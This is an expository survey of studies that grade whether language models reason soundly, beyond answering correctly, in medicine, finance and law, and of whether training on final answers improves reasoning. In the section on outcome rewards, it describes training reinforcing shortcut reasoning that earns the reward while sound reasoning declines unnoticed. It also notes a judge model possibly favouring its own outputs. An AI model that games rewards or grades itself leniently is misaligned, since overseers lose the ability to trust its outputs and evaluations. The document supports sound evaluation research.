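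Radiologists have been similarly positive about a narrower task, explaining mistakes that a model has found in radiology reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists rated the model's explanations 4.57 out of 5 on average, and their ratings agreed closely. Explanations of factual slips, such as confusing left and right, scored 4.63, and explanations of omissions and of conflicts between the description and the diagnosis scored 4.49. The task is more like proofreading than diagnosis, and a mix-up of left and right is easy to explain and verify.

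### Counting the steps an explanation covers

A grader who assigns "partially correct" or four out of five has to decide how much each omission matters. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, left less to the grader's judgment by having physicians list the necessary reasoning steps beforehand. Their test, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public collections, covering areas such as diagnosis, treatment and ethics. Two physicians independently listed the steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

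A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the question, the complete explanation by the model under test and one of the physicians' steps. It answers yes or no to whether the explanation supports that step, and repeats this for every step on the list:

reasoning score = expert steps the explanation supports / all expert steps

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 62-year-old man who develops a fever and a cough a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The question asks which microorganism is the most likely cause. The physicians' reasoning has three steps:

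1. The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New symptoms and a new shadow on the chest X-ray after a week in hospital suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. In patients like this one, who are not on a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

Llama 3.3 70B covered the first two steps but then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored 2/3 for reasoning and zero for its answer. The two scores can differ this much because one missing fact at the end is enough to make the answer wrong.

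The method works much better with the physicians' steps than without them. Experts also graded the explanations of all 12 models in the study, and the correlation between their scores and the judge's was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the model, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the judge had to decide which steps were necessary, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also scored every model far too high, between 82% and 91%, while the experts' scores ran from 45% to 76%.

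The difference is just as clear in the rankings of the twelve models. Zhou and colleagues report a Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two rankings order the same items, of 0.88 with the physicians' steps and 0.06 without them. If there were no ties, the judge and the experts agreed on which model was better in 62 of the 66 pairs with the steps, but in only 35 without them, which is about half, as expected by chance.

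When the judge credited an individual step, it was right about 85% of the time, and it credited about 84% of the steps that the experts did. In one mistake, it credited an idea that the model had considered and later rejected. The judge is therefore more suitable for ranking models over hundreds of questions than for approving the explanation of one patient's diagnosis. Its grading took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents, while the experts took 62 hours. But scores depend on which model is the judge. Three small Llama models gave scores between 70% and 89% to the same explanations that larger judges scored at about 52% to 55%.

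Accuracy and reasoning produced different winners:

| Model | Correct answers | What the reasoning grades showed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 69.2% (highest) | below both of the medical models |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 49.0% | among the top three |
| MedGemma-27B | 38.4% | highest, with 75.9% of steps covered |

HuatuoGPT and MedGemma are models specialised for medicine. Across the test, the average correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores was only 0.44. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to correct answers with flawed reasoning and partly to wrong answers with partially valid reasoning, as in the pneumonia case. They do not report how often each occurred, so a hospital cannot work out from a low correlation alone what share of a model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

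The ranking may also put o3 at a disadvantage. Moëll and colleagues point out that OpenAI hides o3's full chain of thought, so the graders may have seen only a brief account of its reasoning. A model that writes down more of the textbook reasoning has more chances to match a step on the list, even if its answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also checked for memorisation, and estimate that about a quarter of the questions had appeared in MedGemma's training data. On 200 questions that seemed to be new to the models, MedGemma's accuracy fell notably, but the reasoning scores hardly changed. Physicians had written the step lists specially for this test, so a model that had memorised an answer would not necessarily have memorised the steps.

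The formula's main weakness is that it does not penalize false statements. An explanation of the pneumonia case that covered all three steps and then recommended an antibiotic the patient was allergic to would still score 3/3. Sound reasoning, as defined at the start, needs true premises and valid, complete steps, but MedThink-Bench mainly measures completeness. The close match between the judge's scores and the experts' does not solve this problem, because the experts also counted how many necessary steps were present.

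### When similar wording stands in for sound reasoning

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) checks models' explanations against expert reasoning more crudely, using a program to compare the wording. Its questions came from 22 research groups in bioengineering, a field that includes medical sensors, drug delivery and lab-grown tissue. For each multiple-choice question, experts explained why every option was right or wrong. The models first chose an answer, then were prompted separately to explain all four options.

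The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 90% of the questions correctly, but the similarity scores of the most accurate models centred on about 0.5. These scores measure how closely a model's explanation resembles an expert's, so 0.5 does not mean that half of the reasoning was wrong. Two experts who explained the same fact in different words would also score below 1, and a sentence with a misplaced "not" could score highly. Zhou and colleagues tested five automatic measures of text similarity on medical explanations and found that the measures' correlations with physicians' grades ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. *BioEVAL* shows that the models' explanations differed from the experts', but not whether they were worse.

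Experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had got right, without knowing which were which. They wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hard questions and five of the easy ones, often because the wording was ambiguous or more than one answer was defensible. Ye and colleagues excluded all 21 from the final scores, leaving 359. Some apparent failures of reasoning therefore come from the answer key, because a model can reason well about a badly written question and still be marked wrong.

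### Why the results differ

| Study | What was graded | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 169 correct answers from GPT-4V | one physician per question | 35.5% had a flaw in some part |
| Maharana and colleagues | explanations for ten patients | arthritis specialists | 10% to 40% fully correct, for two models |
| Verma and colleagues | 50 explanations per model | three rheumatology clinicians | 12% to 72% correct |
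| Moëll and colleagues | 93 correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 | mainly one clinician | judged sound, without a count |
| Zhu and colleagues | 39 correct predictions | five clinicians | 5% to 8% had a listed flaw |
| Zhou and colleagues | 500 explanations per model | ten medical experts | 45% to 76% of necessary steps covered |

The same grades can give very different impressions depending on whether a study counts parts of explanations or whole answers. The physicians graded three parts for each of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers and found flaws in 82 of the 507 parts, or 16%. So 84% of the parts were correct, but more than a third of the answers had flawed explanations. This gap grows with the length of the explanation, because small chances of error compound over many steps.

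The right count depends on the purpose. If a hospital copies a model's image description into the patient's record, any flaw in the description matters, even if the diagnosis is correct. A doctor who only wants to know whether the main argument for a diagnosis holds may learn more from an overall rating than from a count of every slip.

The quality of explanations also depends on the task. In *ClinicRealm*, explanations based on discharge summaries scored 4.30 for accuracy and safety when the task was to predict death, but 2.80 when it was to predict readmission. Predicting death is easier because the hospital writes the summary after the outcome. Zhu and colleagues removed explicit words such as "deceased", but other clues remained. Readmission happens after the summary is written and depends partly on a patient's social circumstances.

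Models may also perform unevenly at different stages of the same case. Rao, Esmail and Lee, in *JAMA Network Open*, tested 21 language models and found that the leading ones were accurate on final diagnoses but poor at differential diagnosis, which means listing other conditions that could explain the symptoms. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), a summary for clinicians, concludes that such models are not reliable enough for unsupervised decisions. Grading only the argument for the chosen diagnosis could miss this weakness, because that argument may be valid even if the model overlooked other possible conditions.

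Newer models don't necessarily reason more soundly. GPT-4V did worse than the newer models in *ClinicRealm*, but the two studies used different tasks and standards. When the same clinicians graded older and newer models on the same patients, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 36 correct justifications and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10. The next sections cover whether training that improves answers also improves reasoning.

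None of these grades establishes how often a model released in 2026 gives a correct medical answer for bad reasons. The arthritis team repeated its finding, but on models from 2025 and earlier. Zhu and colleagues published in April 2026 but ran their models in 2025. *BioEVAL*, the most recent of these studies (September 2026), measured the similarity of explanations instead of asking experts whether they were sound.

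## What does step-by-step grading show in law and finance?

The medical studies disagreed largely because their graders had to decide for themselves what counted as a flaw. Grading in finance requires less judgment because a program can check the intermediate figures in a calculation. Legal reasoning has few such figures, so graders usually compare a model's argument with a court's or an expert's.

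### Checking a calculation line by line

FinChain, the finance test with the 5% tolerance described in the first section, grades the steps as well as the answer. Xie and colleagues built it from 290 templates, each a small program. A compound-interest template, for example, picks a random deposit, interest rate and number of years, writes the question, and calculates every intermediate figure along with the answer. Because the numbers change each time, a model would find it hard to answer from memory. The templates cover 58 topics, and ten versions of each template gave 2,900 problems. The easiest problems take about two steps and the hardest about four.

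A model may word its steps differently from the reference solution, or split one step into two. The scoring therefore starts by comparing each step in one solution with each step in the other:

step match = similarity in meaning × agreement of the figures

Software estimates the similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. Agreement is 1 if the figures differ by no more than 5%, and 0 otherwise. A technique from speech recognition, dynamic time warping, then finds the cheapest way to pair the two sequences while keeping the steps in order. The combined score adds a little weight for the answer itself:

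alignment = 1 − (total cost of the pairs / length of the pairing)

combined score = 0.9 × alignment + 0.1 × final answer (1 if correct, 0 if not)

Xie and colleagues chose the 0.1 because it made the scores agree best with experts' ratings.

Suppose a problem has two steps and a model gets both figures right, but its wording is 0.7 similar to the reference in the first step and 0.8 in the second. If the penalty for each pair of steps is one minus its match, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.2, the alignment is 0.75, and the combined score is 0.775. A flawless solution therefore loses more than a fifth of the marks for its wording. If the first figure had been wrong and the answer still right, the score would have been 0.46.

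These are some of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Combined score, out of 100 | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.2 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.3 | 84.7% |
| Mathstral (7B) | 59.9 | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 54.0 | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2 | 29.0% |

The strongest models did much better on answers than on steps. Xie and colleagues infer that a correct answer does not guarantee good intermediate reasoning. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where many of them work, makes a stronger claim in the headline of its own account, *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026).

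Other results from the same project suggest that strong models rarely reach right answers through broken steps. MBZUAI reports that GPT-5-mini's solutions were fully correct on 80.5% of 200 hand-checked questions. Its share of correct final answers on the full test was almost exactly the same, which suggests that few of those answers came from broken steps. Financial experts also rated 100 solutions from five models, and their ratings of the reasoning and of the answers had a correlation above 0.94. Mixing weak and strong models makes a high correlation easier to get, but one this high would be unlikely if lucky answers were frequent. Much of the gap for strong models probably comes from wording.

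Weaker models, by contrast, score better on steps than on answers. DeepSeek-R1's result needs some caution, because a newer DeepSeek model got 84% of the answers right. The test limited most responses to 4,096 tokens and used a program to find lines labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, so a model that writes at length in its own format could do badly without being bad at finance.

### Good steps and a wrong figure

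*RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026), the Russian counterpart of FinChain, reported a larger gap of this second kind. It tested eight small open models on 1,000 problems. The models averaged 0.65 out of 1 for their steps, but only 29.4% of their final answers were correct.

In one example, a woman received 307,821 roubles in interest, of which 109,319 was tax-free, and owed 13% tax on the rest. The model correctly calculated the taxable amount as 198,502 roubles, but then multiplied it by 0.13 and wrote 25,705 instead of 25,805. It scored 0.85 for its steps and zero for its answer.

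Arabov concludes that the models can reproduce the structure of a solution but often fail at the final computation. Part of the gap would appear even if the models were equally good at every step, because the answer usually depends on getting all the steps right. An average problem has about three steps. If a model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, it would get all three right about 27% of the time (0.65³), which is close to the observed 29.4%. The marking also allowed a 15% error in an intermediate figure but only 5% in the answer.

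The examples don't always follow these rules. The tax answer is only 0.4% too low, so it should have passed. In another example, an investment earns 12.33% while prices rise by 4.55%. The real return is 1.1233 / 1.0455 − 1, or 7.44%, but the model subtracted one rate from the other and got 7.78%. Arabov marks this wrong, which is fair as a judgement on the method, but the answer is only 4.6% off, so it should have passed under the stated tolerance despite the wrong formula.

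A reference solution can be wrong too. Arabov illustrates the test with a deposit of 50,000 roubles at 7.5% a year, compounded quarterly for two years, and gives the result as 58,123.45 roubles, but the solution's formula gives about 58,011. Avoiding such slips is the main advantage of solutions that a computer can run, so this figure may not have come from the program.

### A correct figure and the wrong decision

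Banks use these figures to make decisions, and a model can calculate a figure correctly but still make the wrong decision. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) has 205 tasks on managing financial risk, 30 of which chain several calculations and rules together. To pass, a model has to get every required figure and decision right.

One of the longer tasks concerns a bank with $100 million in assets and $10 million in equity (what belongs to the owners after debts). Its assets may not exceed 12 times its equity. The following happens:

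1. Interest rates rise, and the bank's bonds lose $2 million. Assets fall to $98 million and equity to $8 million.
2. The bank has borrowed against the bonds, and the lender now demands more collateral. The bank pays $2.67 million in cash, which leaves it with $0.33 million.
3. It must hold at least $1 million in cash, so it borrows $0.67 million. Assets rise to $98.67 million.
4. The ratio of assets to equity is now 12.33, which is over the limit.

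OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got all 11 required figures right, including the new equity the bank would need. A model that failed to reduce the equity in the first step would have calculated a ratio of 9.87 and reported that the bank was safely within its limit.

In another task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did the calculations correctly but reached the wrong conclusion. It estimated a borrower's probability of default at 13.39% after accounting for new evidence, and at 23.62% under stress, which assumes that conditions get worse. The 15% monitoring threshold applied to the stressed probability, but the model compared the threshold with 13.39% and reported no breach.

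A program that checked only the calculations would have found no error, because both probabilities and the expected loss were correct. The model failed to apply the rule to the right number. For the bank, this is worse than a moderate arithmetic error, because a stressed probability miscalculated as 20% would still have triggered the warning.

GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, converted some collateral incorrectly and understated how much the bank stood to lose, but still correctly decided to escalate the case. A bank that copied the figure into a report would understate its possible loss. In another task, a small model called DianJin got 24 of 25 fields right, but gave the amount the bank could pay out as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million.

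Current models made few such mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 90.2% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 88.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 80.0%. Some failures were due to a missing label or a percentage in the wrong format rather than faulty reasoning. Yousefi and colleagues also identified several reference answers that need checking. They did not review all the failures, so the study does not show how often a model calculates correctly but decides wrongly.

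*RiskReason* handled missing information better than RealFin, which kept the original answer key after removing a premise. When a *RiskReason* task lacks necessary information, the correct response is to say what is missing or give the range of possible answers.

### Comparing a legal analysis with an official decision

Law students learn to set out an analysis in four parts: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). For the late claim discussed earlier, the issue is whether the claimant sued in time. The rule is a three-year deadline, the application is that four years had passed, and the conclusion is that the claim fails.

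Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, used this scheme to break down 1,389 official Chinese documents on insider trading, which means trading on confidential information. The team recorded an average of 43 items per case, such as when the information arose, who knew it, what they traded and which provision applied. A model then read a description of the case and wrote its own analysis, which received a score for recall:

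recall = expert items that the model's analysis matches / all expert items

Dates and amounts had to match exactly, while descriptions only needed a similar meaning. An analysis that matched 30 of 40 items would have a recall of 75%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest recall with the standard prompt, at 72.5%.

This does not mean that 27.5% of its reasoning was wrong, because a concise analysis might leave out details that a regulator routinely records. Like the similar medical measure in the last section, the formula doesn't penalise false statements. The items also include dates and amounts, so a model can earn some of the marks by summarising the facts well.

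The team also had a model grade each analysis A, B or C for logic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 out of 100 for logic but only 65.8% for recall, while o1-mini scored 69.7 for logic. Yu and colleagues interpret the high logic scores with low recall as a sign that the analyses were coherent on the surface but departed from how officials reason. However, DeepSeek-R1 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own analyses. Legal experts agreed with its grades for 88% of 380 analyses, but these came from 19 models, so the agreement is weak evidence about how fairly it graded its own.

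Giving a model the experts' reasoning steps did not always help. When the prompt listed the steps in order, GPT-4o's recall rose by 5.7 percentage points, but DeepSeek-R1's fell by 7.2. The experts who examined such cases found misapplied provisions and invented content. A firm that makes an AI system follow its standard memo format would therefore need to test whether the format improves or worsens the analysis.

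### Human rights cases and the four-step test

Most of the models in the Chinese study are now old. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested the more recent GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights about freedom of expression. The Court generally asks four questions in such cases:

1. Did the state interfere with someone's freedom of expression?
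2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to the aim?

The model read the facts of each case, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. It did this with three prompts: one without guidance on the reasoning, one with an expert's description of the four steps, and one based on the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the Court's own and rated how comprehensively the model covered each step. They rated assessments from 22 of the dataset's 30 cases.

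The model covered nearly all the steps even without guidance. The expert's description raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 but did not improve the predictions. Accuracy was 82% without guidance and 77% with either kind. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have done about as well.

Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the ratings and whether the prediction was correct. The average rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones. They conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of legal reasoning.

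That may be true, but this study could easily have missed a relationship between the ratings and correct predictions. Most ratings were 4 or 5, and only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong. The students usually gave scores within a point of each other, but their agreement on comprehensiveness, corrected for chance, was just 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to the clustering of ratings at the top of the scale. Even so, when ratings barely differ from one assessment to another, they can't help much in identifying which assessments lead to correct predictions.

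In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference is a violation, so the analysis could have ended there, but the model went on to the next steps without reaching a firm conclusion on lawfulness. It had also given weight to a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court later overturned.

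The model had not seen the parties' arguments, which put it at a disadvantage on whether the interference was lawful. The European Court treated it as lawful partly because neither side disputed this. The missing arguments are less of an excuse on proportionality, where the model missed the practical point, accepted by the Court, that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages.

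### Right answers with flawed legal reasoning

An older study, *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025), counted how many correct legal answers rested on flawed reasoning, which the other two studies did not. It used 175 multiple-choice questions from a guide to US civil procedure. Human reviewers examined 120 solutions, one from each of four models for the same 30 questions, and sorted the errors into types.

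Errors in a premise could be misinterpretations, irrelevant points or invented facts. The reviewers then classified the conclusion by whether it was right and what was wrong with its premises. One category is "Right Conclusion from False Premise(s)", and another covers right conclusions from incomplete premises.

A model judge then applied the scheme to all 175 questions. GPT-4o answered 73.7% of them correctly, but the judge flagged an error in about 40% of those correct answers. That left 44.5% of the questions answered correctly with no flagged error.

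The human reviewers found errors in far fewer of the correct answers. They judged that GPT-4-turbo had answered 18 of its 30 questions correctly, but found errors in three of those answers, or one in six. The judge's results for the same model on the full set imply a rate of 42%. False alarms could explain much of the difference, because the judge flagged between 6% and 14% of the steps that people considered sound. At a rate of 10%, a flawless solution with 4.6 steps, the average for GPT-4-turbo, would have nearly a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

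In one question, Marla leaves Montana for a two-year course in Denver and may or may not stay. Under US law, her legal home depends on whether she intends to remain "indefinitely", which here only means that she has no definite plans to leave. Her legal home is therefore now Colorado. One model gave this answer after noting that her intent was "somewhat ambiguous". The judge marked that step as a misinterpretation, but the reasoning may have been sound, since Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous.

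### Correct statements with the wrong source

None of these scores shows whether a cited source supports the point it is cited for. This matters because courts have fined lawyers over citations that didn't support their points. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, tested commercial legal research tools on just over 200 questions. These tools search a legal database before they answer.

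The researchers judged separately whether a response was correct and whether its sources supported it. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support a correct one. The analysis of the late claim against a bank, discussed earlier, would count as one because it reached the right conclusion but relied on a case about a different kind of claim.

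Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about a sixth of their responses and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about a third, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. These rates count both false and unsupported statements, so they don't measure how often correct answers had bad citations. The rates are from 2024, and the products have changed since.

The human rights study provides a newer measurement, but it covers only whether the cited passages exist. GPT-5.4 cited only real paragraph numbers from the facts. It cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13 or so, and found more than 80% of the relevant ones it had access to. Citing real paragraph numbers is easier here than in legal research because the model was given the whole document.

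### Grading advice with a rubric

Much professional work, such as advising a client on whether to settle a dispute or how to structure a purchase abroad, has no official decision to compare it with. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test from the data company Scale AI, contains 600 such tasks in finance and 500 in law, collected from 182 professionals. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, which a model judge marks as met or not met.

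The professional who wrote the task gave each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. Criteria weighted 8 or more are those a response must meet to be adequate, while those weighted 1 to 3 cover optional details. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 6, 4 and −8, a response that meets the first two but also has the fault earns 8 (10 + 6 − 8) of the 20 available points, for a score of 0.40.

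A second expert reviewed each task, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But agreement between experts was only moderate (a kappa of 0.59), even though each criterion was supposed to be a clear yes or no.

At release in November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 for finance and 0.50 for law. On the harder half of the tasks, they were 0.39 and 0.37. The researchers chose this half because models had scored worst on it, which partly explains the low scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so these figures probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

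The models were better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at making their work easy to check. Akyürek and colleagues list inaccurate judgements, incomplete reasoning and a lack of transparency about the process among the common failures. The finance criteria have a separate category for transparency, so a response could recommend the right investment and still lose those points because a reader could not retrace how it reached the figures.

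Models with similar total scores can also differ widely by subject. On criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. Web search did not reliably fill such gaps. On the harder legal tasks, it raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. The researchers believe that models did worse with search mainly because they relied too much on what they found instead of giving a coherent answer.

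A rubric total combines scores for the steps, the conclusion, the advice and the presentation, so it is not a measure of sound reasoning. A response with a correct conclusion and poor support could score 0.50, and so could one with careful analysis and a wrong conclusion. A bank or law firm would have to look at the individual criteria to tell them apart.

### One path or several

Financial calculations are easier to grade than legal arguments, but they too can be done correctly in more than one way. To find what 1,000 becomes after two years at 10%, one person might calculate 1,100 and then 1,210. Another might square 1.1 to get 1.21 and multiply by 1,000. Both are right, but their first figures differ, so grading each step against a single reference solution would penalise one of them. A grader can avoid this by recalculating each line instead of looking for a match.

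Some financial terms also have several accepted definitions. In one *RiskReason* task, Claude used a simple average to calculate a measure of price swings and got 50.27, while the reference answer, based on a different kind of average, was 50.81. Yousefi and colleagues say that the task should specify the method before anyone treats the whole difference as the model's error.

Defining a term often can't settle a legal disagreement. Two judges may accept the same facts and the same four-step test and still disagree about whether a restriction was proportionate. A model that followed a dissenting judge's reasoning would get a low score against the majority's judgment, even though a lawyer might find its assessment respectable. A measure such as IRAC recall therefore shows how closely an argument resembles the official one, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the argument is unsound.

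Graders can still check for what any acceptable argument needs. A human rights assessment must address all four questions, and if it finds the interference unlawful, it must conclude that there was a violation. A brief must deal with the controlling authority and cite sources that support its claims. *PRBench* partly does this by asking for criteria that most readers would agree on. But such criteria leave out many of the contested judgements that clients pay lawyers to make, and a grader assessing those has to accept more than one answer.

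The same difficulty arises in finance wherever a rule has to be applied to figures. When Gemini compared the 15% threshold with the wrong probability, it had the facts and the rule but made what a lawyer would call an error of application. That task specified which probability to use, but if a bank's policy referred only to "default probability", two careful analysts could disagree about whether the loan had breached the threshold, and recalculating the figures would not settle it.

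## Does reasoning become sounder as answers become more accurate?

The expert grades of reasoning in the last two sections are mostly for models that newer ones have already replaced. The newer models answer more questions correctly. If they also reason better, a bank or hospital could deal with some of the flaws by waiting for a better model.

Researchers can compare models to see whether the more accurate ones reason more soundly. But to find out whether training on final answers improves reasoning, they need to compare a model before and after that training. A newer model may reason better because it is larger or learned from better text, even if rewarding correct answers did nothing for its reasoning.

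The result also depends on what researchers count. Suppose an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 10 of them with flawed reasoning, and its successor answers 90 correctly, 18 of them with flawed reasoning. The number of correct answers with sound reasoning has risen from 40 to 72. But the reasoning is still flawed in one of every five correct answers, so someone who receives a correct answer has no more reason than before to trust the argument behind it.

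### What a reward for the right answer teaches

Outcome grading, which scores only the final answer, can still encourage sound reasoning because sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But an unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

In an invented example, 40 of a model's 100 attempts are sound and 60 are not. Sound attempts earn the reward 90% of the time, missing it only when the answer key is wrong or the model writes down the wrong letter at the end. Unsound attempts earn it 30% of the time. The model therefore collects 36 rewards for sound attempts and 18 for unsound ones. If it learns to produce each kind in proportion to these rewards, two-thirds of its next attempts will be sound. Repeating the process gives:

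| Rounds of training | Sound attempts | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 54% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 70% | 14% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 2% |

The reasoning improves quickly here, although nobody has graded the steps. But suppose the unsound attempts rely on a shortcut, like the branch name in the loan files described earlier, that gives the right answer to 95% of the training problems. Each round now slightly favours the shortcut. After ten rounds, the share of sound attempts falls from 40% to 28%, while accuracy rises from 93.0% to 93.6%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see a small improvement and miss the decline in sound reasoning.

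The effect of outcome training on reasoning depends on how often unsound attempts reach the right answer, compared with sound ones, on the training problems. Multiple-choice questions reduce the advantage of sound reasoning, because a model that has reasoned badly can still guess correctly.

Some kinds of unsound reasoning also lead to correct answers more often than others. In the small sample of flawed solutions from Do and colleagues described earlier, an outcome reward would have reinforced those with relevant, coherent steps more than twice as often as the rest. The errors most likely to survive training may therefore be those in coherent arguments, where readers are least likely to notice them.

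Do and colleagues also tested whether better steps produce better answers. They told two reasoning models to keep every step relevant and coherent, without training them further. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose by an average of only 1.1 percentage points.

### School mathematics in 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early comparison of outcome and process training. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on solutions that ended with the right number. For process training, the model imitated solutions worked out by people, and some versions then learned from a process reward model trained on human judgements of 1,560 solutions.

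At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions. The researchers took the most common answer (a majority vote) or used a reward model to select one. People then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers for each model.

| Training | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
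| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then final answers | outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then step rewards | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models in the table got almost the same share of answers wrong, but the one trained only on final answers had faulty steps behind nearly twice as many of its correct answers. Checking only the answers would have missed this difference. Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound steps require either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They compare 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers alone with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

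Outcome training looks better in the table when the model has first imitated human solutions. Adding it to such a model changed the rate of faulty steps from 11.4% to 12.1% under majority voting, and from 4.4% to 3.7% with the reward model. Both changes are well within the noise, so outcome training did not clearly improve or worsen the reasoning the model had already learned. The researchers did not count faulty steps before training the model that began without imitation, so we can't tell from its rate of 19.8% afterwards whether outcome training made its reasoning better or worse.

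The raters also disagreed a good deal. The 12.4% averages the 2.1% of solutions in which both raters found an error and the 22.8% in which at least one did. The corresponding figures for the best process-based method are 0.5% and 7.1%, so the ranges overlap.

The most surprising result came from the outcome-trained reward model, which had learned only to predict whether a solution would end correctly. Its ratings agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the outcomes it had learned from. One plausible reason is that a faulty step is a good sign of a wrong answer, and noticing the fault is easier than solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to these problems. A faulty solution to a school maths problem seldom reaches the right whole number.

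### Harder problems, more faulty steps

Two years later, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba examined much harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions from 12 open models and had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise find the earliest error in each. Among the solutions with correct answers, the share that contained an error rose steeply with difficulty:

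| Problem set | Level | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These figures come from 200 solutions for GSM8K and 500 for each of the other sets. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the team called in up to two more when the first three did not. It discarded the solutions on which they never agreed, about 30% of the total. This probably removed flawed solutions more often than flawless ones, since experts who agree that a solution is wrong can still disagree about where it first goes wrong, so the true rates of flawed solutions may be higher.

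Solution length explains little of the increase, although harder problems have longer solutions and so more chances for error. A typical GSM8K solution had about five steps and a typical Omni-MATH solution about eight. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, the rates in the table would imply an error in about 0.7% of steps for GSM8K and 9% for Omni-MATH.

Another part of the increase arises because a model solves fewer hard problems soundly, so lucky answers make up more of its correct ones. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems soundly and reaches the right answer by luck on three of the other ten. About 3% of its correct answers are lucky. On a harder set, it solves ten soundly and is lucky on 27 of the other 90. In both sets it is lucky on 30% of the problems it doesn't solve soundly, but on the harder set about 73% of its correct answers are lucky. If users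 move on to harder problems as a model improves, they can therefore see correct answers with flawed reasoning as often as before, even if the model's reasoning becomes sounder on every fixed set of problems.

The error rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and none stood out as notably worse. Since the models differed widely in ability, there is little sign that the more accurate ones reasoned much more soundly when their answers were correct. Zheng and colleagues think the results show a limitation of training that rewards only final answers. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not compare any model before and after such training.

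IneqMath, a 2025 test, covers inequalities, where guessing an answer is often much easier than proving it. Suppose a model must find the largest number *C* such that *a*² + *b*² is at least *C* × *ab* for all positive *a* and *b*. It could try *a* = *b* = 1, find that *C* can't exceed 2, and answer 2. This is correct, but one case does not show that 2 works for every pair. The proof relies on the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative.

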